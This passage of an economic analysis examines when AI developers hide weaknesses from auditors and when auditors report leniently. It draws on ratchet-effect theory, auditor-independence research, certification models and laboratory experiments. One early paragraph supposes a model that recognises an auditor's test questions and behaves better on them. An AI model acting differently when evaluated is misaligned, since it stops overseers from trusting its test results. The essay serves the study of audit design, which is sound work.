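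Now suppose another firm will take any worker for a fee of 25 in the second period. The able worker can move there and keep 25, so the first firm cannot charge more than 25 either. Revealing ability then brings the worker a total of 50, compared with 37.5 for hiding it. The rival doesn't need to know who is able, since ability moves with the worker.

This remedy fails if the hidden fact concerns the job. Kanemoto and MacLeod contrast their result with Robert Gibbons's 1987 result, in which the firm does not know how difficult the work is and all piece-rate contracts are inefficient. Suppose all workers are equally able, but one firm's machines make the work easier than its managers realise. A worker who reveals this will face a higher fee and cannot escape it by leaving, because the worker cannot take the machines to another firm. Kanemoto and MacLeod think the contrast may help explain why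 piece rates are common in farm work and sales.

A fault in an AI model resembles a worker's ability, since it stays with the developer when it changes auditors. A fault in the auditor's test is more like an easy machine, which a worker leaves behind when changing jobs. Suppose a developer notices that its model recognises an auditor's questions and behaves better on them. If the developer reports this, the auditor will write a harder test. The developer cannot keep its advantage by moving to a rival, because the rival uses different questions. Competition among auditors therefore gives developers little reason to point out weaknesses in an auditor's methods.

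### The same choice with auditors

The following example applies the theory to an audit, using invented figures. A developer knows of a weakness in the controls on its internal models. If it reveals the weakness, its present auditor will impose a burden of 10 at the next audit, in extra tests, safeguards and fees. A rival auditor would impose only 4, but moving to it carries a switching cost of *S*. Hiding the weakness carries a burden of 6, including the work of keeping it from the auditor and the risk of being caught.

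A developer that reveals the weakness can stay or move, so it bears the smaller of 10 and 4 + *S*. It reveals the weakness if that amount is below 6.

| Switching cost (*S*) | Burden if it stays | Burden if it moves (4 + *S*) | Cost of revealing | Cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Reveals |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | Hides |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 6 | Hides |

The developer reveals the weakness only if the cost of changing auditors, *S*, is less than 2. It may never have to change, because at *S* = 1 the current auditor can keep the client by limiting its demands to 5. At *S* = 4 the developer would change auditors if the weakness were revealed, but it still prefers to hide the weakness. Clients may therefore hide weaknesses from an auditor even when they are able and willing to leave it.

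Charness and colleagues suggest that competition also reduces concealment by making it less certain that the two sides will meet again. Their laboratory results, covered in a later section, fit this explanation. Suppose *S* = 8, but the developer and auditor have a 50% chance of parting for an unrelated reason, and a successor would never learn of the weakness. The expected cost of revealing the weakness falls from 10 to 5, so the developer reveals it. A rule requiring developers to change auditors regularly could have this effect, but each change would discard what the previous auditor had learned.

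Deeper access for auditors can lead a developer to disclose a weakness even without competition between auditors. If an auditor could read enough internal records to raise the cost of hiding from 6 to 11, the developer would reveal the weakness at any switching cost.

### Where audits differ from jobs

Employers compete for able workers because those workers are valuable to them, but a developer with a serious fault is not an especially attractive client. If a rival auditor would impose a lower burden on that developer, it must have some other reason, and whether competition helps the public depends on that reason. The rival may know a cheaper way to fix the fault, or it may be lenient.

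Suppose the present auditor imposes a total cost of 10 on the developer, 7 for repairing the weakness and 3 for fees and duplicated tests. If a rival imposes only 4 in total and has no cheaper way to make the repair, it must be requiring at least 3 less spending on the repair. Competition has then made the developer more willing to disclose the weakness because disclosure leads to a less complete repair. This could still be better than concealment, since an auditor can't require the repair of a weakness it doesn't know about. It could also be worse, if the lenient auditor's approval persuades customers that the developer has fixed everything.

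In the labour models, the higher fee mostly moves money from the worker to the firm, so society loses little when competition prevents the increase, and it gains because able workers stop holding back. In a safety audit, however, the extra demand on the developer may be the purpose of the audit. Even an auditor with no rivals could get the developer to reveal a weakness by promising never to impose more than 5 for a weakness the developer reports itself. This promise is harmless if it limits fees and duplicated tests, but not if it limits repairs.

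Changing auditors does not help a developer if someone other than the auditor imposes the burden. If one regulator would impose the full 10 no matter who reports the weakness, the developer hides it whatever the switching cost. The same is true if the regulator imposes 7 and auditors compete only over the other 3, because 7 already exceeds the cost of hiding. A developer's own safety framework can have a similar effect if it commits the company to a costly precaution once any auditor finds a certain dangerous ability. Freixas and colleagues mention pollution rules for cars as another setting for the ratchet effect, and a carmaker that shows it can meet a tighter limit cannot choose a different regulator.

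Publishing an auditor's findings also prevents the developer from escaping their consequences by moving to a rival auditor. Kanemoto and MacLeod's result holds when the first employer's information stays private, but every later auditor can read a published finding. If the rival in the example would impose 9 after reading the report, the developer hides the weakness even when moving is free. By this reasoning, METR's right to publish what it finds at Anthropic could give Anthropic more reason to hide a bad result from METR.

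In the example, confidentiality terms like OpenAI's, which keep an auditor's findings from its successor, lower the burden that a rival would impose but raise *S*.

When outsiders can see past performance, people with good results want to display them. Laffont and Tirole contrast their own model, in which an agent may try to seem inefficient, with one by Bengt Holmström. In Holmström's model, a competitive market rewards past performance, so the agent tries to prove that he is efficient. A developer with strong safeguards would likewise want auditors to publish what they see. Publication therefore encourages developers to be open about their strengths and conceal their weaknesses.

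Where the law allows it, a developer can also go without an auditor. If doing so costs it only 3, perhaps in lost customers, it can safely reveal the weakness and then end the relationship when the auditor asks for repairs. The auditor knows about the weakness but has no later audit in which to act on it.

### What the auditor stands to lose

Switching costs affect what auditors report as well as what developers tell them. The standard account is DeAngelo's *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981), which starts by assuming that an auditor's costs fall as it gets to know a client. Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986) summarises and criticises the argument.

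Suppose an audit relationship lasts two years. The auditor's costs are 100 in the first year and 70 in the second, and changing auditors costs the client 10 in disruption. In the second year a new auditor would have to charge 100, so the client would pay its existing auditor up to 110 rather than switch. That is 40 more than the existing auditor's costs. Economists call this 40 a quasi-rent, meaning income above avoidable cost that the auditor earns only if the client stays. Auditors competing for the client in the first year expect to earn this 40 later, so they bid the fee down from 100 to 60, a discount known as low-balling.

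An auditor that starts at a loss is tempted to be lenient in its second report because of the 40 it can still earn. The temptation would exist even if it had charged its full costs at the start, since the first-year loss is already in the past. Regulators have worried that such an auditor will be lenient to stay and recover the loss. *Effects of Initial Audit Fee Discounts on Audit Quality* (2013), which uses 992 annual observations of German companies from 2005 to 2011, finds that auditors systematically cut their first-year fees but finds no difference in audit quality.

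An auditor that writes a harsh report risks losing the quasi-rent. Its expected loss is

chance that the client leaves × quasi-rent.

Higher switching costs make the client less likely to leave but increase the auditor's loss if the client does leave. To see how these effects combine, suppose the two sides split the benefit of staying together equally, so that the auditor charges its own costs plus half the switching cost. A client that leaves avoids this extra charge, so its net cost of leaving is half the switching cost. Suppose also that after a harsh report the client would pay between 0 and 100 for a milder auditor, with all amounts equally likely.

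| Switching cost | Quasi-rent | Chance that the client leaves | Auditor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 180 | 90 | 10% | 9 |

Raising the switching cost from 20 to 100 makes an auditor more tempted to be lenient, but raising it from 100 to 180 reduces the temptation. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pressure is fairly low when the auditor has little to lose or the client is nearly certain to stay, and greatest when the client is valuable and could plausibly leave.

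That combination is likely in AI. An auditor with deep access is hard to replace, which in an ordinary market would make the client unlikely to leave. But a developer that can do without an audit can leave without finding a replacement. If that raised the chance of leaving in the last row from 10% to 50%, while the auditor still had 90 at stake, the expected loss would rise from 9 to 45. Even an auditor that takes no fees, such as METR, has something at stake, because it would lose its access.

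Auditors who know they are leaving have no quasi-rent left to protect, so they should report more harshly. In *An Examination of the Terminal Year in an Auditor-Client Relationship*, Aier, Jones and colleagues find that auditors in the last year of a relationship are more likely to warn that a client may not survive as a business and to criticise its internal controls. This fits the theory, but a harsh report may also have caused the client to leave. Outgoing auditors also charge higher fees, which Aier and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater bargaining power.

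### How much one client matters

DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to be honest. If those clients discover that the auditor was lenient and leave, it loses their quasi-rents too. Simunic and Stein describe this income as a "collateral bond". Large firms have more to lose than small ones, so DeAngelo expected them to be more independent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, similarly treats the spread of fee income across clients as the main private incentive for good audits.

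In the middle row of the table, a harsh report has an expected cost of 25 and each client is worth 50. If outsiders discover leniency 5% of the time and all the auditor's other clients then leave, leniency has an expected cost of 50 for an auditor with 20 other clients, so the auditor does better to be honest. With two others, the expected cost is only 5, and leniency is more profitable. The two expected costs are equal at ten other clients. An auditor with only one other client would be deterred only if discovery were at least 50% likely.

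Auditors of frontier models have so few possible clients that they are closer to the bottom of that range. Other developers also might not leave an auditor because it had been lenient to one of them. Simunic and Stein complain that DeAngelo says little about why clients want credible audits, and a developer that mainly wants a favourable report might prefer the lenient auditor. They also note that nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall significantly as they gain experience with a client. A later section covers more recent measurements of the cost of changing auditors.

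Even in a large firm, a single office or unit can depend on one client. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) studied the five largest American accounting firms. Their biggest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of all the companies they audited. In the local offices that signed the reports, the average client accounted for about 8% of the sales of all the office's clients, and losing a large one could mean job cuts and lower pay for partners. An Australian standard suggested that an office should get no more than 15% of its fees from one client. By the same reasoning, the unit of Accenture that audits Anthropic might depend on that work even though the whole firm does not.

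However, dependence did not make these offices lenient. Among 2,439 companies in financial difficulty in 1996, Reynolds and Francis found that auditors were more likely to warn about a company's survival if it was a large client of the local office. They think the auditors were protecting their reputations and avoiding lawsuits. For example, a claim for a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five, sent the paper to the American securities regulator when it was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. The result covers a single year and may not apply to AI auditors, which probably have less to fear from investors' lawsuits than financial auditors do.

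## Theory of auditor reputation and of licensed private regulators

DeAngelo expected auditors with many clients to be honest, because they would lose those clients if outsiders caught them being lenient. The strength of this incentive depends on how likely outsiders are to catch a lenient auditor, how soon they would do so, and how much future income the auditor would lose.

### When honesty pays

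Suppose an auditor earns 10 a year because outsiders trust it, and would lose this income for good if they caught it passing a client that should have failed. It values money a year from now at 0.9 of the same money today, a figure economists call the discount factor. Its future income is therefore worth 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 today. Passing the failing client would bring a one-off gain of 12, and outsiders would find out with probability 0.2. The auditor does better to be honest if

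chance of exposure × present value of future reputation income > one-off gain.

The expected loss is 0.2 × 90 = 18, so the auditor is honest. If a new auditor takes half of the original auditor's business, the expected loss falls to 9 and the original auditor passes the client. These figures are illustrative, and the table shows how two other changes would affect the result.

| Situation | Future income at risk | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Honest if the gain is 12? |
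|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 90 | 0.2 | 18 | Yes |
| A rival takes half the business | 45 | 0.2 | 9 | No |
| A rival takes half the business and makes exposure more likely | 45 | 0.3 | 13.5 | Yes |
| One auditor, but exposure comes four years later | 59 | 0.2 | 11.8 | No |

The entry of a rival therefore does not always make auditors lenient, because a rival that examines the same model may expose an auditor's mistakes. In this example, the rival has to raise the chance of exposure only from 0.2 to about 0.27 to make up for the auditor's lost income. But OpenAI's four auditors cover separate subjects, so they do not check one another.

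### Why honest certification may favour a single certifier

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that could take bribes. In each period a new producer arrives with one product, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers learn the quality only after using the product. For a price *p*, the certifier will test the product and publish its true quality. It can also offer to certify the product as perfect, without testing it, for a bribe. Buyers always discover a false certificate afterwards and never trust that certifier again.

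Suppose testing costs nothing and the certifier gets the full value of any bribe. At a certificate price of *p*, only producers with a quality of at least 2*p* buy an honest certificate, and buyers value the remaining products at *p* on average. A producer with a bad product would therefore pay up to 1 − *p* for a perfect score. A single honest certifier earns the most, 0.125 per period, at a price of 0.25, when half of producers buy certificates. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future income is worth 1.125, which is more than the largest bribe, 0.75, so it stays honest. If two certifiers shared the market equally, each one's future income would be worth only 0.56, so each would take the bribe, and no other price would keep them both honest.

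Strausz finds that if certifiers compete on price, one of them ends up with the whole market. The price falls to the lowest level at which a single certifier would stay honest, about 0.13 in this example. Buyers would not trust a cheaper certificate, because they know the certifier would have too little to lose.

In Strausz's model, a certifier that cares less about the future may have to charge more than the profit-maximising price to stay honest. A higher price leaves better products uncertified, so having no certificate is worth more and a bad producer will pay less for a false one. The effect is tiny in the example, where the lowest discount factor that allows honesty falls from 0.857 to 0.854.

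Strausz uses the same reasoning to explain why producers don't vouch for themselves. If four producers take turns selling, each sells only every fourth period, and at a discount factor of 0.9 its future sales are worth too little to stop it from lying. A certifier that serves all four has enough at stake to be honest. This advantage is less clear in AI, where auditors have few clients and a large developer may have more to lose from a scandal than its auditor does.

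He also warns that the American law separating auditing from consulting, passed after the Enron scandal, could make auditors less honest because they would have less future income to lose if caught. That seems right for consulting work from other clients. Consulting fees from the client under audit can instead make auditors less honest, since that client may withdraw the work after a harsh report.

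The case for a single certifier depends on buyers always discovering false certificates. If they discovered only one in five, even the single certifier in the example would take the bribe. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that less precise certificates reduce the threat of bribery, since they limit the bribes that producers will pay. For example, a plain pass is worth less to a bad producer than a false perfect score.

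### When income comes from one product

Whether reputation keeps an auditor honest also depends on where its income comes from. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models a credit rating agency that rates complex financial products and also has other business. In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from the other business. The agency would lose that income if caught inflating ratings, but cannot increase it by being lenient about complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough.

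A good reputation can make an agency less honest, possibly because people who trust an agency blame its failures on bad luck. Suppose a highly rated product defaults 5% of the time if the agency is honest and 30% of the time if it is lenient. After one default, investors who were 99% sure that the agency was honest are still 94% sure, while those who were only 60% sure are now 20% sure. A well-trusted auditor can therefore survive a failure that would ruin a newer one.

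By this reasoning, a firm such as Accenture has an advantage over a small auditor that works only on frontier models, because Accenture has many clients outside AI who might leave after a scandal. Its other business with Anthropic gives it no such advantage.

The value of a reputation also changes with economic conditions. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro say it depends on fees, default rates and competition for analysts, among other things, and find that ratings are less accurate in booms. AI auditing has grown during a boom, when a lenient auditor could win a lot of work before anyone discovered its mistakes.

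Cole and Cooley are more optimistic in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even when issuers pay for them, although issuers can still distort what investors see by withholding some ratings. They see regulators' reliance on ratings as a problem. When a rule requires a rating, an issuer may need one whether or not investors believe it. A law requiring AI developers to get a certificate could similarly protect an auditor's income after informed readers had stopped trusting the auditor.

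### Why AI failures may not discipline auditors

AI audits are harder to prove wrong than most ratings. A dangerous ability might go unused for years, or show up only in a later model that the auditor never tested. If the ability does cause harm, the auditor can say that its report covered an earlier version or a narrower question. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, provide some evidence sooner, but they do not necessarily show that a particular auditor was careless.

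Several auditors may also share the blame for one failure. If they all passed the same model, a developer has no obvious reason to replace one with another. Honest auditors can suffer too, because a disaster that one auditor missed may discredit the whole field. Suppose there is a 40% chance that other auditors' mistakes destroy everyone's reputation. In the first example, the expected loss from leniency then falls from 18 to 10.8, because the auditor might lose its reputation anyway, and it now does better by being lenient.

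The honesty condition also fits nonprofit auditors less well. METR takes no fees that a new rival could reduce, though it could still lose access to models, donations or influence. Its donors presumably want accurate findings, which gives it a reason to be strict that a commercial auditor may lack. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* (Mahenc, 2017) models a certifier of products' environmental quality that cares about both revenue and social welfare, and finds that it can be honest only if it gives more weight to welfare than to revenue. Even so, a nonprofit that believes its access makes the world safer might soften a report to keep that access.

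### Licences in place of reputation

If outsiders are unlikely to punish a lenient auditor, the government could do so instead. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a system of licensed private regulators, an idea first circulated in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, which would be a client of such regulators.

Under their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as low rates of fraudulent bank transactions or self-driving car accidents. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve these outcomes, and audits them afterwards. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulator can set requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. A bank's regulator might, for example, build software that automatically samples the bank's transactions.

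Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving standards to industry lets private companies make choices that belong to voters. Under their scheme, government sets the goals and competing private regulators choose how to meet them. They expect competition to encourage regulators to invest in better technology, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. They do not claim that the scheme would work in all circumstances.

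In the honesty condition, the government's audit replaces exposure by the public, and losing the licence replaces losing customers' trust. Losing the licence could be a much stronger threat, because a regulator without one loses all its regulated business at once. Whether clients want an honest regulator also matters less, as long as the government does.

Competition can also make the threat of revocation more credible. If there were only one licensed regulator, revoking its licence would leave every developer without a regulator. Suppose this regulator earns 10 a year and has 90 at stake, and the government catches half of its lenient decisions but is willing to revoke the licence in only one in five of those cases. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 90 = 9, which is less than the gain of 12 from leniency. If three regulators shared the same income, each would have only 30 at stake. But if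 the government would then revoke the licence in nine out of ten cases, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, so each regulator would do better to be honest.

### How the government should pay auditors

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market of this kind with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, in which the government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones in advance. Each auditor first chooses whether to invest in good tests. In the main simulations, a high-quality auditor catches unsafe behaviour 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of payoff on each company it audits. A low-quality auditor catches nothing and breaks even.

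The companies see which kind of auditor they have, then race to bring a new AI capability to market. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only if its auditor is high-quality. In one main case, an unsafe company develops its AI 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, it must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

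The pay-off formulas show how a high-quality auditor can deter unsafe behaviour. If a company's rival is unsafe and the auditor is low-quality, the company's pay-off is about 30 if it is unsafe too, but −1 if it is safe, because it would pay for precautions and lose the race. With a high-quality auditor and the same unsafe rival, its pay-off is about 25 if it is unsafe and 39 if it is safe.

Bova et al. compare two ways of paying auditors. With "adversarial" incentives, the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. With "vigilant" incentives, it pays every auditor but takes the money back from those that missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives an auditor's pay-off when the payment is 1.2.

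| What companies do | Adversarial, high-quality auditor | Adversarial, low-quality auditor | Vigilant, high-quality auditor | Vigilant, low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, auditors never profit from investing in good tests. Even when every company is unsafe, an auditor expects a bounty of only 0.72, less than the cost of 1. A bounty above 1.67 would cover the cost for a while, but companies that saw good auditors would start behaving safely. The auditors would then have no unsafe companies to catch and would stop investing. With vigilant incentives, auditors profit from good tests in the bottom row, where the tests change what companies do.

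Bova et al. work out where behaviour settles by assuming that players tend to copy more successful peers and occasionally try a new strategy. They focus on a "dilemma zone", in which companies would be unsafe if left alone but society would prefer them to be safe. With adversarial incentives, no auditor invests there in the long run, and companies behave as if there were no auditors. With vigilant incentives, many auditors invest, and unsafe behaviour becomes less common but does not disappear. This is because auditors can grow complacent when companies are always safe, as the top row suggests. Making even 20% of the payment a bounty destabilises the market.

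Bova et al. also compare the market with a government regulator that always catches 60% of unsafe behaviour. The regulator eliminates unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone, but it also slows companies down when the risk is low enough that society would prefer speed. Bova et al. therefore favour the market when the government is unsure how dangerous AI is. At first, this comparison counts only the companies' gains and losses. When Bova et al. add large harms to the public, overregulation stops being an important concern, which weakens the case against a strict government regulator.

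Bova et al. acknowledge several simplifications in their model. It leaves out collusion and competition between auditors, so its finding that 10 auditors do as well as 50 is little evidence about the effects of market structure. Bova et al. expect that if auditors competed, having few of them would lower the share of good ones even further. Reducing the number of AI companies to 10 makes vigilant incentives less effective in the model, and frontier AI has fewer than 10 leading developers. Companies in the model also cannot shop for an auditor or hide evidence from one, so it does not cover the two forms of evasion that matter most for competition.

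The vigilant scheme also relies on the government always discovering what an auditor missed. If the government discovered it only some of the time, a low-quality auditor would often keep its payment. With a payment of 1.2, investing in good tests would be profitable only if the government discovered more than 83% of missed cases. If it discovered only 20%, the payment would have to exceed 5. Bova et al. accept that the government must monitor AI companies independently, which requires some of the expertise that private auditors were supposed to provide.

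### The objection from credit ratings

Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competing auditors would put speed and cost ahead of safety. He criticises both Hadfield and Clark's proposal and Fathom's similar scheme for independent verification organizations, the kind of private body that California's 2026 law also covers.

As Scholl describes it, Fathom's scheme is weaker than Hadfield and Clark's. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that were certified would get partial protection from liability. The verifier's only meaningful penalty would cut off its own revenue, whereas Hadfield and Clark's regulators could penalise a company that would still have to buy services from them or a rival.

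Scholl's main evidence is the record of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified the agencies, but banks could take a product to a more compliant agency if the first refused it a top rating. An agency that refused would lose market share immediately, while any penalty for inflated ratings would come perhaps a decade later and be too small to threaten its survival. Scholl adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and that a regulator might be equally reluctant to revoke an important auditor's licence.

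He also doubts that customers would demand strict audits. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because they would suffer if it burned down. Buyers of AI may bear only a small part of the harm it could cause, so some might prefer a verifier that requires little and leaves the developer free to work on new features.

One remedy is to assign auditors at random, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient one. Scholl objects that auditors would then have no reason to compete by improving their tests, which was the point of having a market. The government could reduce this problem by assigning more clients to auditors with better records, but it would need a reliable way to measure those records.

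Hadfield and Clark's design partly addresses the comparison with rating agencies. A regulator would keep its licence only if it achieved the government's target outcomes, so pleasing its clients would not be enough. Vigilant incentives could add an immediate financial cost to missing unsafe behaviour. Both depend on the government's ability to identify a lenient auditor early enough to punish it. Scholl assumes that the government cannot do this, or would not act if it could. The dispute therefore depends largely on how quickly and reliably a government can measure an auditor's quality.

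The answer probably varies by risk. Banks process so many transactions that a regulator that was lax about fraud would soon have visibly worse results. Catastrophes are rarer, so they provide much less evidence. Suppose a lenient auditor's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a strict auditor's clients have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the lenient auditor would still have a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the strict one. A government that judged auditors only by whether disasters had occurred could hardly tell the two apart.

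Bova et al. suggest judging auditors by their ability to spot small departures from safety standards, which are more frequent than serious ones. They warn that this works only if the methods that detect small problems also detect serious ones.

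## Laboratory experiments on the ratchet effect, and whether they hold outside the laboratory

Kanemoto and MacLeod's theory predicts that able workers will stop hiding their ability once another employer is willing to hire them. This prediction is difficult to test in a real workplace, because researchers would have to know how much each worker could produce and change the number of employers. Charness and colleagues tested it in a French laboratory, where they could control both.

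### The food stand experiment

Participants played either firms that owned food stands on a university campus or able workers who rented the stands and kept the takings. Effort cost a less able worker 0.01 × output² and an able worker 0.005 × output². Takings minus the cost of effort were therefore highest at an output of 50 for a less able worker, who made 25 before rent, and at an output of 100 for an able worker, who made 50. Workers could choose only these two outputs.

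Each round had two stages. In the first, the firm charged a rent of 15 for one week. It then saw the worker's output, but not the worker's ability, and set the rent for the next two weeks at either 30 or 66. One in three workers was able. A firm that demanded 66 from a less able worker got nothing, because two weeks at the stand were worth only 50 to that worker. Demanding 66 was therefore worthwhile only if the firm thought the probability that its worker was able was above 30/66, or about 45%.

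An able worker who expected the firm to use what it learned faced this choice:

| First-stage output | First-stage earnings | Rent in second stage | Second-stage earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (reveals ability) | 35 | 66 | 34 | 69 |
| Low (hides ability) | 22.5 | 30 | 70 | 92.5 |

Hiding cost the worker 12.5 in the first stage and gained 36 in the second.

Charness and colleagues ran nine sessions, three in each of three conditions, with 159 participants, mostly engineering and business students. Computers played the less able workers, who always chose low output and refused the high rent. Participants first played five rounds that had only the first stage, then 20 two-stage rounds, with new partners in each round. They earned about €14 on average.

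With no competition, each firm dealt with one worker for both stages. If no one chooses at random, the only equilibrium is for every able worker to hide their ability. The firm then learns nothing from low output, so it still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its worker is able, and it charges 30. This condition had 14 able workers and 42 firms.

In the excess-firms condition, two firms made offers to each worker. The outside firm had not seen the worker's output, so it should offer 30, and the current firm has to match that or lose the worker. An able worker can safely reveal their ability and earn 105 over both stages. This condition had nine able workers and 54 firms.

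In the condition with excess workers, each firm had two workers to choose from. If the first worker it approached refused, it made the same offer to the other. In equilibrium, a firm that has seen high output charges 66 for the stand. A firm that has seen low output offers the stand to the other worker at 30, and that worker accepts. An able worker who hides their ability therefore earns 22.5 in the first stage and nothing in the second. This condition had 16 able workers and 24 firms.

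### How many able workers hid

Able workers understood the basic choice. In the one-stage rounds, where they had no reason to hide their ability, they chose high output 95% of the time. In the two-stage rounds, their choices depended heavily on competition.

| Condition | Prediction | Low first-stage output by able workers | Share in each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | Hide | 171 of 280 (61%) | 52%, 74%, 59% |
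| Excess firms | Reveal | 0 of 180 (0%) | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Excess workers | Reveal | 19 of 164 (12%) | 8%, 4%, 27% |

The 61% average combines people who had worked out that hiding their ability was profitable with others who had not. Of the 14 able workers who faced no competition, nine revealed their ability only rarely, usually in the early rounds. Four others always revealed it, and one seemed to choose almost at random. The chance of high output fell by about 2.7 percentage points per round, with nearly all of the fall in the first ten rounds. The evidence for this trend is weaker when the analysis allows for repeated choices by the same person. When there were excess workers, one participant produced 11 of the 19 low outputs.

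Every session without competition had more hiding than any session with it. Treating each session as one observation, Charness and colleagues report p = 0.05 for both comparisons, the smallest value a one-sided test can give with three sessions on each side. Treating each able worker as a separate observation gives p = 0.002, but this overstates the certainty because participants in the same session interacted with one another. The effect is large, but it comes from only 39 able workers, all students.

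### Why competition worked in both directions

The firms' offers help explain the workers' choices. The table shows estimates of what an able worker with a stand in the first stage would earn on average, based on the reported frequencies of those offers. The estimates assume that the worker accepted any second-stage offer and then chose high output.

| Condition | Expected earnings if the worker reveals | Expected earnings if the worker hides |
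|---|---|---|
| No competition | 72 | 88 |
| Excess firms | 104 | At most 92.5 |
| Excess workers | 69 | 62 |

With no competition, firms charged the high rent 92% of the time after high output and 12% of the time after low output, so hiding brought in about 16 more than revealing.

When there were more firms than workers, only 30% of firms charged the high rent to a worker who had revealed high ability. Those that did usually lost the worker. In all 48 cases where the current firm asked for 66 and the rival asked for 30, the worker left. A high-ability worker received at least one low-rent offer 97% of the time, so revealing ability carried almost no risk.

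With excess workers, firms charged the high rent after high output 94% of the time, yet workers still revealed their ability. Hiding it with low output gave them little protection, since firms turned to the other worker 37% of the time after low output, compared with 9% after high output. Firms also demanded the high rent in 46% of cases after low output, so a worker who hid their ability and kept the stand might still have to pay it.

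Firms in this condition did not closely follow the predicted equilibrium, in which they always turn to the other worker after low output and never charge the high rent. Workers still had good reason to reveal their ability. Charness and colleagues argue that a worker has little to gain by hiding information from a firm they may not deal with again. In a 2008 version, they also suggested that workers revealed their ability in order to win another contract, because firms prefer workers who can pay more. The firms' offers fit both explanations.

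Workers were therefore candid in both competitive conditions, but they gained much less from being candid when they were the ones competing. Able workers earned an average of 104 per round with excess firms, 80 with no competition and 44 with excess workers, including rounds in which they never got a stand.

### Scarce auditors and the cost of moving

In this comparison, the firm stands for the auditor and the worker for the developer. The excess-firms condition resembles a market where each developer can choose among several auditors, while the excess-workers condition resembles one where developers compete for scarce auditors' time. Taken at face value, the experiment suggests that a shortage of auditors need not lead developers to conceal information.

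This depends on developers needing the auditor. A worker who lost the stand earned nothing, but a developer with no legal duty to be audited might be relieved if a busy auditor saw nothing alarming and went elsewhere. Losing the auditor would then reward concealment instead of punishing it. The comparison works better if a developer must have an audit before selling its model, or if customers insist on one.

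A market with few auditors could also resemble the experimental condition with no competition. If a developer and its auditor expect to keep working together and neither has a good substitute for the other, the developer has the same reason to hide a weakness as able workers had for hiding their ability when they faced only one firm.

Moving between firms was free in the experiment. Charness and colleagues argue that their predictions would still hold with small moving costs, and the payoffs can be used to work out how large those costs could be. With rents of only 30 and 66, an able worker facing the high rent would leave for a cheaper stand as long as moving cost less than 36. If the firm could instead charge any rent, while less able workers still paid 30, it could charge a worker known to be able 30 plus the cost of moving. The worker would then reveal their ability only if moving cost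 less than 12.5, the amount they would lose in the first stage by hiding it.

The lower limit is probably the better guide, because an auditor can adjust its demands in small steps. That limit is only an eighth of the 100 an able worker could gain in the second stage before paying rent, so moderate switching costs could preserve concealment. However, no participant in the experiment faced such a cost.

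The benefit of excess firms may also depend on repeated dealings. In *Hidden Information, Bargaining Power, And Efficiency*, Cabrales, Charness and Villeval (2011) studied contracts between principals, who offered the terms, and agents, who had private information. They compared one-to-one matching with cases in which a principal could choose among three agents or an agent between two principals. In an earlier version, which Charness and colleagues summarise, the two sides dealt only once. Contracts remained inefficient when principals competed for agents, but became much more efficient when agents competed to be hired. This suggests that adding auditors may do little to reduce concealment in a one-off audit, where the developer has no later audit to fear.

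### Why other experiments found less hiding

In Chaudhuri (1997), *The Ratchet Principle in a Principal Agent Game with Unknown Costs*, principals set an output quota in each of two periods, and agents were equally likely to have high or low costs. Agents very often revealed their costs, although in theory they would have done better to hide them. But principals frequently failed to use the information to set a harder quota.

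Cardella and Depew (2016) point out in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* that agents had little reason to restrict output when principals seldom punished high output. The agents' candour may therefore have been less naive than it looked. Charness and colleagues suggest instead that agents were candid because the game was fairly complicated and participants had no familiar story to help them understand it.

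The evidence is mixed on whether a realistic context changes how people play. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, studied Chinese students and managers in a game between firms and central planners. Some sessions described the players as managers and planners, while others used no labels. The labels led the actual managers to play more strategically but made little difference to the students. Charness and colleagues also used students, so their food stand story may have mattered less than their simple design, which gave each side only one important choice.

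In Cooper and colleagues' experiment with students and managers, participants moved towards hiding only gradually and never fully converged on it. Multiplying the stakes by five made them play more strategically from the start. AI developers have experienced staff and a great deal of money at stake, so they probably resemble the managers, who had dealt with planners in real life, more than the students. Developers may therefore work out the benefits of hiding faster than most participants did.

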